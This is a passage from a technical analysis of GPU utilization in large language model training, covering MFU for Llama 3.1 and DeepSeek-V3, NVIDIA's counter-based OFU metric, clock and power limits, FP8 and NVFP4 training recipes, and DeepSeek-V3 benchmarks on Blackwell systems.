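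HBM bandwidth cannot explain all of this drop either. At an MFU of 59.67%, the A100 spent the equivalent of 40% of its time on something other than peak-speed arithmetic. Even if HBM bandwidth had limited all of that time, MFU on the H100 would have been 43%, provided the GEMMs stayed compute-bound. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the drop to communication that no longer overlaps with arithmetic. The H100 computes more than three times as fast as the A100, but its NVLink connections are only 1.5 times as fast, so the arithmetic often finishes before the transfers do.

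Llama 3.1 had the same imbalance. In each layer, the eight GPUs of a server exchange activations four times in the forward pass and at least four times in the backward pass, and Chu and colleagues report that the GPUs wait for these exchanges. At NVLink's full speed of 450 GB/s in each direction, the exchanges take 21% as long as the layer's GEMMs would take at peak throughput. On an A100, the figure would be 10%. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this waiting by splitting GEMMs into chunks and transferring data for one chunk while computing another.

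MegaScale's pipelines were also idle less, for only 3.6% of the computing time, because its model was small enough for eight stages and each group had 32 sequences. With as little idle time, Llama 3.1's MFU would have been about 44% instead of 41%. An attention kernel as efficient as FlashAttention-2 on the A100 would have added about another percentage point.

Reduced clock speeds may account for a few more percentage points. Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day as midday heat slowed the GPUs, but this doesn't tell us their average clock speed.

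Adding GPUs lowers utilization mainly when it leaves each GPU with less work or makes it exchange data with more partners. Fernandez and colleagues found that throughput per GPU fell by 37% from 128 to 2,048 H100s for a 7-billion-parameter model with its weights spread over all the GPUs. Splitting each matrix among a few GPUs recovered much of the loss. MegaScale's utilization fell by only four percentage points between 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) simulates training runs and finds that throughput stops growing in proportion to the number of GPUs only at about 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 26 times the size of Llama 3.1's run. Meta's losses therefore seem to come from its batch size, memory and network rather than from a general limit on runs of this size.

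Other evidence suggests that the typical drop from the A100 to the H100 was much smaller than 14 points. According to a Meta talk at the 2024 @Scale engineering conference, Llama 3 achieved almost three times the TFLOP/s per GPU of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on A100s. The H100's peak is 3.2 times the A100's, so MFU fell only slightly. Deepak Narayanan's lecture slides list 405 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 41% of peak, for Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 H100s. A model with about 500 billion parameters reached 460 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 46%, on the same number of GPUs. Megatron-LM reached 47.8% on 6,144 Ampere GPUs in Jiang and colleagues' tests, though with a smaller model.

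### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of denominator

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth NVIDIA cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with regulations. All but the first three of the model's 61 layers contain experts, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

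Unlike Meta, DeepSeek did most of its GEMMs in FP8. It kept attention, normalization, expert selection and the output layer in BF16 or 32-bit formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough data to derive the MFU of the pretraining run:

1. By the 6N rule, 37 billion active parameters require 222 billion FLOP per token.
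2. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. The run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds.
4. Each GPU therefore averaged 343 TFLOP/s.

This is 35% of the chip's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s but only 17% of its FP8 peak of 1,979. Calculated the same way, Llama 3.1's throughput averaged almost the same, 342 TFLOP/s, over its whole run. The two runs look equally efficient when measured against the BF16 peak, but DeepSeek-V3 looks half as efficient when each run is measured against the peak for its main GEMM format.

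*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a later paper by the same company, reports higher MFUs of 38.94% and 43.73%, both relative to the BF16 peak. Training speed was almost the same, at 272.8 billion tokens per day, or 1,542 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 1,543 in the original run. The difference in MFU comes from how the paper counts attention.

| FLOP counted | Billion FLOP per token | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
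|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 342 | 35% | 17% |
| Including attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Including attention to the full sequence | 280 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The model's dimensions confirm this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, with 192 numbers in each query and key and 128 in each value. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention to the full sequence requires 61 billion FLOP per token over the forward and backward passes, and attention to only earlier tokens requires half that. Subtracting either amount from the matching count leaves 219 billion FLOP per token, which is six times the model's 36.5 billion active parameters, excluding the embedding table.

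All three counts leave out a module that DeepSeek added to predict one token further ahead. If the module was active during the measurement, it added about 4% to the arithmetic.

Because the run mixed formats, a better ceiling on speed comes from dividing the FLOP in each format by that format's peak throughput. About 214 billion FLOP per token could run in FP8, and 36 billion, for attention and the output layer, had to run in BF16. At peak throughput, these would take 108 and 37 microseconds, for a total of 145. The run took 649 microseconds of GPU time per token, so the GPUs ran at 22% of the maximum speed for this mix of formats.

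FP8 may still have been worthwhile at such low utilization. It at best halves the arithmetic time of the GEMMs, and it also saves memory and network traffic. Measuring the gain would require running the full model in BF16 on the same GPUs.

### Memory and interconnect limits in DeepSeek-V3

Zhao and colleagues write that models have outgrown HBM, creating a memory bottleneck. Their worked examples of limited memory bandwidth are about text generation. For training, they describe problems with memory capacity, the interconnect and the hardware's support for FP8.

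The interconnect affected DeepSeek-V3's design most. Zhao and colleagues estimate the usable bandwidth per GPU at 160 GB/s over NVLink and 40 GB/s over the InfiniBand network between servers. DeepSeek ruled out tensor parallelism because NVLink was too slow for it. The company spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, which reduced InfiniBand traffic.

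In DeepSeek-V3's training, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that processes one set of tokens while exchanging data for another. The exchange occupied 20 of each GPU's 132 multiprocessors, which left 15% of the matrix units idle.

To fit the run in limited memory without splitting the matrices, DeepSeek stored many activations in FP8 and Adam's two averages in BF16. It also recomputed normalizations, SwiGLU outputs and some of the attention projections in the backward pass, which took much less work than repeating the whole forward pass.

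Converting activations to FP8 added HBM traffic. In the backward pass, the GPU also had to read the stored FP8 values, transpose them, convert them with new scale factors and write them back. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build the conversion into the transfer from HBM.

Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.93 seconds, in which the pipeline was idle for 2.06 seconds and the optimizer update took 0.29 seconds. Reading and writing HBM takes up very little of the update time. If the GPUs share the work evenly, each reads and writes about 7 GB, which takes 2 milliseconds.

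The byte counts from the example layer give a rough estimate of how much time the forward and backward passes spend moving data to and from HBM. In DeepSeek-V3, normalization, SwiGLU, routing and format conversion move about 2.3 MB per token in each layer, or 140 MB across all layers. Moving this data takes 42 of the 649 microseconds per token. The next table compares this result with Llama 3.1's second configuration, which used short sequences on 16,384 GPUs.

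| Share of step time | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic at peak speed | 41% | 22% |
| Idle pipeline | 10% | 10% |
| Tensor-parallel exchanges at full NVLink speed | 8% | – |
| Arithmetic lost to multiprocessors reserved for communication | – | 4% |
| Memory-bound operations at full HBM bandwidth | 1% | 6% |
| Everything else | 40% | 58% |

The memory-bound share is larger in DeepSeek-V3 because FP8 requires conversions and each token passes through nine experts. Real kernels rarely sustain full HBM bandwidth, but even at half the rated bandwidth the share would be only 13%.

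"Everything else" includes GEMMs and attention kernels that run below peak, communication that the schedule does not hide, and delays caused by slow machines. In DeepSeek-V3, Hopper's handling of FP8 adds further overhead. The matrix units keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add FP8 products. So after every 128 products, DeepSeek's kernels move the partial sums to the general-purpose units, which apply the scale factors and add the sums in 32 bits. Another group of threads can keep the matrix units busy in the meantime, but Zhao and colleagues still list the frequent data movement as a source of inefficiency. Blackwell's matrix units apply the scale factors themselves.

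### Later runs

The MFU figures available for later runs are hard to compare. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a 352-billion-parameter MoE model whose MFU fell from 32.48% to 27.89% as the number of GPUs grew and the batch size stayed fixed. As with Llama 3.1, MFU fell because each pipeline had less work to fill it. When the batch size grew with the number of GPUs, MegaScale-MoE reached 1.74 to 1.79 times the throughput of Megatron-LM on the same model.

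Innata-0's 25.3% utilization on H100s and Beam's 21% on B300s are also well below Llama 3.1's 41%. Beam's 21% is still 473 TFLOP/s per GPU, more than the 400 that Meta got from each H100, but the models differ too much for this comparison to show how much the newer chip helped.

For some of the largest models, only a GPU count or an outside estimate of MFU is public. Meta used 100,000 GPUs to pretrain Llama 4, and the share of time spent on useful training falls substantially at that scale, according to a later @Scale talk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an estimate of 40% to 50% for GPT-4's MFU. Developers who publish an MFU have often spent months tuning the run, so ordinary jobs on the same chips probably reach a lower MFU.

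## What hardware counters recorded on production jobs

Ordinary training jobs reach a lower MFU than the runs companies publish. In a review of its own GPU clusters, NVIDIA found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% it considers healthy. MFU was available for only about a fifth of the workloads, because each training program has to count its own FLOP. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore developed Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which they calculate from two readings from the GPU's built-in counters, without information about the model. Their May 2026 paper compares OFU with reported MFU on 608 jobs and on one pretraining run with 6,144 GPUs.

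### How OFU works

One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are executing instructions, and the other gives the clock speed. Then

OFU = share of cycles with active matrix units × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

On an H100, each of the 132 multiprocessors completes 4,096 BF16 FLOP per active cycle. Multiplying these two numbers by the clock speed and the share of cycles that are active gives the chip's FLOP/s. The rated peak is the same product with every cycle active and the matrix units at their maximum clock of 1,830 MHz. OFU is the first product divided by the second, so the 132 and the 4,096 cancel. The FLOP per cycle of any other number format would cancel too, so OFU can be calculated without knowing the format. If the matrix units are active in 60% of cycles and the clock averages 1,500 MHz, OFU is 0.60 × 1,500/1,830, or 49%.

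Pedersen and colleagues tested OFU on 3,500 GEMMs of random shapes, 500 for each of seven combinations of chip and format. In FP16, FP8 and NVFP4, OFU differed from the true utilization by an average of 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. It was usually too high, because the matrix units also process the padding that fills incomplete tiles. Correcting for padding cut the average error on the H100 to less than 0.1 points in FP16 and FP8, but an error of about one point remained on the GB200.

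OFU is closer to HFU than to MFU because it includes recomputed operations. For an 8-billion-parameter video model on 256 GB200 GPUs, the reported MFU was 26% and the OFU was 34%. Adding the repeated forward pass to the FLOP count raised the reported figure to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as correcting an error, but by the usual definitions 26% was the MFU and 33% is the HFU.

### 608 jobs on H100s

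A research group at NVIDIA ran the 608 jobs between August 27 and September 10, 2025, using the company's Megatron-LM software. Mean MFU was 25.1% of the BF16 peak, or 248 TFLOP/s per GPU, and mean OFU was 25.0%. Meta reached 400 TFLOP/s per GPU on the same type of chip when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs.

| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU, % | Mean gap between MFU and OFU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
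| 8 | 6 | 28.7 ± 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 ± 3.3 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 ± 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3 ± 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 ± 12.6 | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1 ± 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9 ± 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2 ± 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9 ± 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 ± 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4 ± 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 ± 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 ± 0.1 | 1.5 |

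The 288-GPU group inflates the mean, because the software overcounted the FLOP of some of its jobs. Without that group, mean MFU is 23.3%.

MFU does not fall steadily as jobs get larger. The 608 jobs used only 80 configurations, and MFU hardly varied within some of the groups with similar GPU counts. Those groups probably consist of a few models run many times, so differences between groups may reflect the models as much as the number of GPUs.

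Even without the 288-GPU group, the group averages range from 12% to 35% on chips with the same peak FLOP/s and HBM bandwidth. Some models need more bandwidth than others, but setup mistakes can matter just as much. At another NVIDIA lab, a robot-model training run on 256 H100s had an unexpectedly low OFU. A profile showed that someone had left on a debugging option that made the GPUs validate every data exchange over a slow connection between CPUs. Turning it off raised OFU 2.5-fold.

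These were research jobs at one company, so the average may not hold elsewhere. But 25% is probably a better guess than 40% for an ordinary H100 job.

### Miscounted FLOP

One of the 288-GPU jobs had a reported MFU of 54.3%, which would have made it one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its OFU was 25.6%. The job trained a 16-billion-parameter MoE model that shrinks each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM counted FLOP as if the experts worked on all 2,048 numbers, which inflated the total for the whole model about threefold. With the correct count, MFU was 18.5%.

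That still leaves a seven-point gap between MFU and OFU. Full activation recomputation would explain most of it, since it would raise 18.5% to 24.6%, and padding in small expert GEMMs could explain the rest. Pedersen and colleagues do not break the gap down.

Another error affected models that combine attention with Mamba layers, which summarize earlier tokens in a running state of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The software counted every layer as attention plus a dense feed-forward block. It reported an MFU of 24.5% for one such job, whose OFU was 15.6%. After a fix, it reported about 18% for jobs with a similar model, within one percentage point of their OFU.

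Both errors raised the reported MFU and occurred in widely used software when researchers tried a new architecture. Published MFUs for MoE and hybrid models may contain similar mistakes, which readers can catch only if the developer also gives the training speed and the model's dimensions. DeepSeek gave both for DeepSeek-V3, so readers can trace its two MFU figures to different ways of counting attention.

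### Clock speed and power

No program can reach an OFU of 100% if the chip has to lower its clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues ran a BF16 GEMM with 16,384-wide matrices continuously on an H100. Its arithmetic intensity of 5,461 FLOP per byte is more than 18 times the ridge point, so HBM bandwidth did not limit it. The clock fluctuated between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the 1,830 MHz that the rated peak assumes. At that average speed, the chip can do at most 731 TFLOP/s, below its rated peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

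An H100 can sustain about 700 watts, according to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026). In heavy arithmetic, most of this power goes into switching transistors, which takes more power at higher clock speeds and voltages. As the chip approaches the limit, it lowers both, which slows it down.

Llama 3.1's 400 TFLOP/s was 41% of the H100's rated peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 55% of the 731 TFLOP/s ceiling for a continuous GEMM. A GPU draws less power while it waits for data, so the clock was probably higher in Meta's run than in a continuous GEMM. The run's ceiling was therefore probably between 731 and 989 TFLOP/s. HBM has its own clock, so its bandwidth does not drop when the matrix units slow down. At 731 TFLOP/s, the H100's ridge point falls from 295 to 218 FLOP per byte.

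Memory traffic can slow a compute-bound kernel by using up power. Kuruppu and colleagues changed an attention kernel so that pairs of multiprocessors shared data that each would otherwise have loaded from the cache. With heads of width 256, the matrix units were active in about 95% of cycles before and after the change, but throughput rose by about 3% because moving less data left power for a higher clock speed.

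*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compares the H100 and H200 on 64-bit GEMMs under equal power limits. The H100 was slightly faster because the H200's memory drew more power, leaving less for its multiprocessors. Extra HBM bandwidth can therefore slightly slow operations that don't need it.

### GEMM speeds by number format

Shorter formats speed up GEMMs by less than their rated peaks imply. Pedersen and colleagues timed square GEMMs in these formats on a GB200 and compared them with the same GEMMs in TF32, a 19-bit format with half the rated peak of BF16. The table gives the speed-ups for matrices at least 4,096 wide.

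| Format | Rated speed-up over TF32 | Measured | Estimated from OFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 | 6.75 |

NVFP4 was therefore 3.4 times as fast as BF16, short of the rated four times. Speed-ups get closer to their rated values as the matrices grow. Scale factors cause part of the shortfall, because a typical tile needs four times as many scale-factor blocks in NVFP4 as in FP8. OFU overestimates NVFP4's speed-up by 11%, so comparing the OFU of runs in different formats slightly favours the format with fewer bits.

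### The 6,144-GPU run

Pedersen and colleagues also analysed 711 hours of a pretraining run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The model, an MoE with Mamba and attention layers, normally trained in a mix of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but the developers switched to BF16 alone several times while debugging. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant after these switches, and MFU rose only because BF16 has a lower peak throughput.

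To calculate MFU for a mix of formats, Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak. As with DeepSeek-V3's mix of FP8 and BF16, the shortest possible time is the sum of Fᵢ/Pᵢ, where Fᵢ is the FLOP done in a format with peak Pᵢ. Dividing the total FLOP by this time gives

effective peak = ΣFᵢ ÷ Σ(Fᵢ/Pᵢ),

which is the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by FLOP. Suppose a GB200 does 70% of its FLOP in NVFP4, 10% in FP8 and 20% in BF16. Out of every 1,000 TFLOP, the NVFP4 work takes at least 0.07 seconds, the FP8 work 0.02 and the BF16 work 0.08. The total is 0.17 seconds, so the effective peak is about 5,900 TFLOP/s. A simple weighted average would give 8,000, which is too high because the BF16 work takes almost half the time.

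If this GPU achieved 1,000 TFLOP/s either way, its MFU would be 17% in the mix and 40% in BF16 alone. These numbers are hypothetical because Pedersen and colleagues plot the run's MFU and OFU only relative to its mean MFU.

In the real run, OFU and MFU both rose during the BF16 periods and agreed to within one percentage point on average in both modes. A counting error therefore cannot explain the rise in MFU. The matrix units were active for a smaller share of the time in mixed precision than in BF16.

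In the hypothetical example, the matrix arithmetic needs at least 40% of each step in BF16 and 17% in the mix. If the other 60% had stayed the same, switching to the mix would have made training 1.3 times as fast. For throughput to stay constant, the time spent on everything else must have grown by more than a third. There are several possible reasons:

- Format conversion takes time, as it did in Tao and colleagues' MXFP8 runs on the B300.
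- Conversion also adds many small kernels, and the CPU may not launch them fast enough. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes this as a particular problem for models with many small experts.
- Slow BF16 GEMMs may have hidden data transfers that faster GEMMs no longer cover. According to the Megatron Core paper, exchanging tokens between experts takes about 20% of training time within a GB200 rack before optimization.
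- The expert GEMMs may have been too small to gain much from NVFP4.
- The developers used BF16 for debugging, so other settings may have differed too.

HBM bandwidth directly affects only conversion and small GEMMs. OFU is equally low whether the matrix units are waiting for HBM, the network, the CPU or a conversion kernel, so this run is not evidence for or against a memory wall. Separating the explanations would require profiling every kernel in both modes with all other settings held constant. The run shows that a large NVFP4 job can gain nothing from a fourfold higher GEMM peak, at least with the software of the time.

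### How NVFP4 pretraining works

A faster format helps only if the model still learns as much from each token. Before rounding to NVFP4, software divides each block of 16 values by its scale factor, which brings the largest value to about 6. An outlier can therefore cause small values in the same block to round to zero. For example, if the largest value is 3, the scale factor is 0.5, and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero because the smallest nonzero magnitude is 0.5.

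NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a recipe that limits the damage:

1. Keep about 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones, in BF16 or MXFP8. Training diverged when every linear layer used NVFP4.
2. Before the GEMM for the weight gradients, multiply both inputs by a random Hadamard matrix, which spreads each outlier over 16 values. A four-wide version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The two transforms cancel in the product.
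3. Use one scale factor for each 16 × 16 block of weights. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, and square blocks ensure that it uses the same rounded weights as the forward pass.
4. Round gradients up or down at random, in proportion to how close they are to each neighbour. A value of 2.25 becomes 2 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time, so the errors average out.

The attention operations, normalization and output layer stay in BF16 or 32 bits, and the optimizer keeps its values in 32 bits. The Hadamard transforms add to the conversion work.

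NVIDIA used the recipe for a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the format of each part:

| Part of the model | Format |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers, including the experts | NVFP4 |
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 |
| Linear layers around attention | BF16 |
| Layers that shrink and restore the vectors sent to experts | BF16 |
| Layers that predict additional tokens | BF16 |
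| Embeddings | BF16 |
| Output projections of Mamba layers | MXFP8 |

### Accuracy of models trained in NVFP4

NVIDIA first tested the recipe on a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. For most of the run, the model's loss was less than 1% higher than that of the same model trained in FP8, and the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, 56.7% against 59.5%, although NVIDIA suspects noise in the test. The experiment didn't measure NVFP4's speed because, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it simulated the format by rounding the values and then multiplying them in BF16.

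A higher loss can cancel a gain in speed, because the developer can make up for it only by training longer. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the loss was 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. At the same rate, closing a remaining gap of 0.8% would take nearly 30% more tokens, roughly canceling a 1.3-fold speed-up. This is a rough estimate from a single experiment, and it may overstate the extra training needed, since small gaps in loss have had little effect on task scores.

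NVIDIA has since trained much larger models with actual NVFP4 GEMMs, including Nemotron 3 Super, which trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end, the gradients for 7% of its parameters were exactly zero, partly because NVFP4 rounds very small values to zero. NVIDIA tried switching to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens, which lowered the loss but did not improve task scores.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens. It resembles the model in the 6,144-GPU run but may be a different one. At three points during training, NVIDIA started a copy that continued in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss in the main NVFP4 run was less than 0.4% higher than in the copies. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better than these copies, which inherited weights from NVFP4 training.

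Training diverged twice. The first time, NVIDIA had tried to reduce network traffic by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Going back to 32 bits fixed it. NVIDIA did not find the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching the whole model to BF16 did not stop it, so NVFP4 arithmetic at that point was probably not the cause, though earlier NVFP4 training could have contributed. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and shortened the run.

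Newer recipes have narrowed the gap with BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a refinement reduced it from 0.94% to 0.59% on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined several improvements and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The final training loss was just under 1.2% above BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% above for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger. The largest improvement came from replacing random rounding of the gradients with a method that introduces less error and using better scale factors in the backward pass.

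Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. When they used NVFP4 in every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged only after 300 billion tokens. An NVFP4 benchmark run that ends earlier would not reveal such a problem.

Their improved recipe still needs the last 15% of the network in BF16. If 15% of the GEMM work is in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4, the effective peak is about 6,900 TFLOP/s on the GB200 and 16,200 on Rubin, less than half of Rubin's NVFP4 rating. Rubin's advantage over the GB200 shrinks from 3.5-fold to 2.3-fold. If those layers used MXFP8 instead, an option in NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, Rubin's effective peak would be about 30,400 TFLOP/s and its advantage would return to 3.5-fold.

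## DeepSeek-V3 training on GB200 and GB300 racks

NVIDIA has benchmarked DeepSeek-V3 on Hopper and on four Blackwell systems, which helps separate the effects of memory capacity, interconnect and software. The GB200 and GB300 have the same dense FP8 peak (5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU) and the same HBM bandwidth (8 TB/s), but the GB300 has 288 GB of memory instead of 186 GB. The B200 and B300 are slightly slower versions of the same chips, installed in eight-GPU servers rather than 72-GPU racks.

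### Memory per GPU

Training in BF16 with Adam takes 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for its gradient, and 12 for the 32-bit master copy and Adam's two averages. For 671 billion parameters, that is 12 TB, or about 47 GB per GPU if split evenly across 256 GPUs.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3's weights, gradients and optimizer state take 68.5 GB per GPU in a layout with four pipeline stages of 64 GPUs. The model's dimensions explain the figure. A GPU in a full stage works on 16 layers and holds 4 of the 256 experts in each layer, or 2.8 billion expert parameters. It also holds all of the stage's attention and shared-expert weights, another 3.7 billion parameters. Weights and gradients for these 6.5 billion parameters take 36.4 GB (at 2³⁰ bytes per GB). The optimizer state takes the other 32.1 GB, nearly all of it for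 the experts, because the 64 GPUs divide the optimizer state for the weights they have in common.

Activations take another 131 GB, for a total of 199.5 GB. They need so much space because the pipeline starts several sequences before the first one finishes its backward pass, and it has to store activations for all of them.

| GB per GPU | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 80 | 186 | 288 |
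| Left after weights, gradients and optimizer state | 11.5 | 117.5 | 219.5 |
| Activations | 131 | 131 | 131 |
| Shortfall | 119.5 | 13.5 | none |

### What a memory shortage costs

NVIDIA's software can save memory in several ways. The savings in the next table are for the same 256-GPU layout.

| Measure | GB saved per GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply routing weights before each expert's last GEMM | 26.3 | None |
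| Store GEMM inputs in FP8 | 16 | Format conversion |
| Recompute attention up-projections | 30.4 | About 2.6% more arithmetic |
| Recompute normalization | 8.2 | Extra HBM traffic |
| Recompute SwiGLU | 3.8 | Extra HBM traffic |
| Store Adam's averages in 16 bits | 10–12 | Negligible |
| Move optimizer state to CPU memory between updates | 15–20 | 0.1–0.2 seconds per step |

The first measure only reorders two operations. The router gives each chosen expert a weight, which normally multiplies the expert's output, so the backward pass needs that output. Applying the weight before the expert's last GEMM gives the same result and lets the software discard the output.

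The largest saving comes from DeepSeek-V3's attention design, which compresses queries, keys and values into short vectors and then expands them with GEMMs called up-projections. The expanded vectors take a lot of memory, but the up-projections use only 54 million weights per layer. Repeating the up-projections instead of storing their outputs adds about 6.7 billion FLOP to the roughly 260 billion each token requires.

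Full recomputation adds much more overhead. It increases the arithmetic by about a third and, in an MoE model, also repeats the exchange of tokens between experts. A run with an MFU of 33% would drop to about 25%.

The measures in the table do not save enough memory for an H100. Even if all the savings except the last added up without overlap, each GPU would still need about 104 GB. NVIDIA therefore ran its H100 benchmark on 1,024 GPUs with eight pipeline stages instead of four, split the attention matrices between pairs of GPUs, and still recomputed the up-projections. In the same paper, NVIDIA recomputed only dense feed-forward blocks in the GB200 benchmark and nothing in the GB300 benchmark.

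Moving activations to CPU memory is another option. In one DeepSeek-V3 test, it cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB and throughput from 945 to 930 TFLOP/s, a loss of 1.6%. For Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from Alibaba, the same technique raised throughput from 800 to 920 TFLOP/s. It freed enough memory for NVIDIA to stop splitting matrices between pairs of GPUs and to spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16. The 15% gain roughly indicates how much a poor layout can reduce throughput, although it combines two changes.

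Extra pipeline stages add little idle time in these benchmarks because each step contains many sequences. For the latest results, the formula in the Llama 3.1 section gives idle time equal to 0.4% of the computing time for the GB300's two stages and 1.2% for the GB200's four. The effect of smaller micro-batches is harder to isolate. In early 2026, NVIDIA used micro-batches of two sequences on the GB300 and one on the GB200, but by August it used one on both, and the GB300's lead had grown.

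### Exchanging tokens between experts

Under expert parallelism, GPUs exchange tokens twice per MoE layer in the forward pass. Each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and those GPUs send the results back. Each exchange is called an all-to-all because every GPU in the group sends data to every other. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so a forward pass requires 116 exchanges, and the backward pass requires another 116.

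If a GPU has T tokens of width h, sends each to K experts and belongs to a group of E GPUs, it sends about

T × K × h × (E − 1)/E

values per exchange. For 4,096 tokens, 8 experts, a width of 7,168 and a group of 64, this comes to 462 MB in BF16. An NVLink connection on a GB200 can send that in about 0.5 milliseconds. On H100s, a group of 64 covers eight servers, and most of the data has to cross a network that carries 50 GB/s per GPU, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

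NVIDIA's HybridEP software shortens the exchange by not sending duplicate copies of a token between servers. The table gives HybridEP's measured times for sending tokens to the experts.

| GPUs in the group | GB200, µs | H100, µs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 391 | 661 |
| 16 | 578 | 1,485 |
| 32 | 612 | 3,064 |
| 64 | 675 | 4,626 |

The exchange takes 1.7 times as long with 64 GPUs as with 8 on the GB200, and 7 times as long on the H100. Returning the results takes about as long as sending the tokens. At the speeds in NVIDIA's March benchmarks, all the exchanges together would take 16% of GPU time on the GB200 and 36% on the H100 if no arithmetic overlapped with them.

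As in DeepSeek's original run, the H100 software overlaps one micro-batch's exchange with another's arithmetic, so exposed communication takes less than 5% of the step. But the exchange again occupies 20 multiprocessors, which makes the GEMMs about 20% less efficient. Communication can therefore lower MFU considerably even when a profile shows almost no waiting. The overlap also needs extra buffers, which leave less memory for activations. The GB200 benchmark did not use this overlap.

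Results from the eight-GPU servers show how much the larger NVLink domain helps. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for its Megatron Bridge training software, listed these speeds for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs in MXFP8:

| Chip | Eight-GPU servers, TFLOP/s | 72-GPU racks, TFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 732 (B200) | 1,090 (GB200) | 1.49 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 814 (B300) | 1,290 (GB300) | 1.58 |

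The chips themselves differ much less. On Qwen3-30B, an MoE model small enough for eight GPUs, the B200 reached 618 TFLOP/s and the GB200 reached 599 TFLOP/s.

On the eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA kept each group of experts within one server to avoid the slow network between servers. Each GPU then holds 32 of a layer's experts, instead of 4 or 8 in the racks. This leaves room for fewer layers per GPU, so the pipeline needs 16 stages and is idle for 5.9% of the computing time. Each expert also receives only 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 8,192, which makes its weight-gradient GEMMs memory-bound if they accumulate in 32 bits. On the B300, reading and writing these gradients would take about 20 microseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take 9. The extra 11 microseconds are about a tenth of the gap between the B300 and the GB300. HBM bandwidth matters here only because the interconnect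 limits how many tokens each expert receives.

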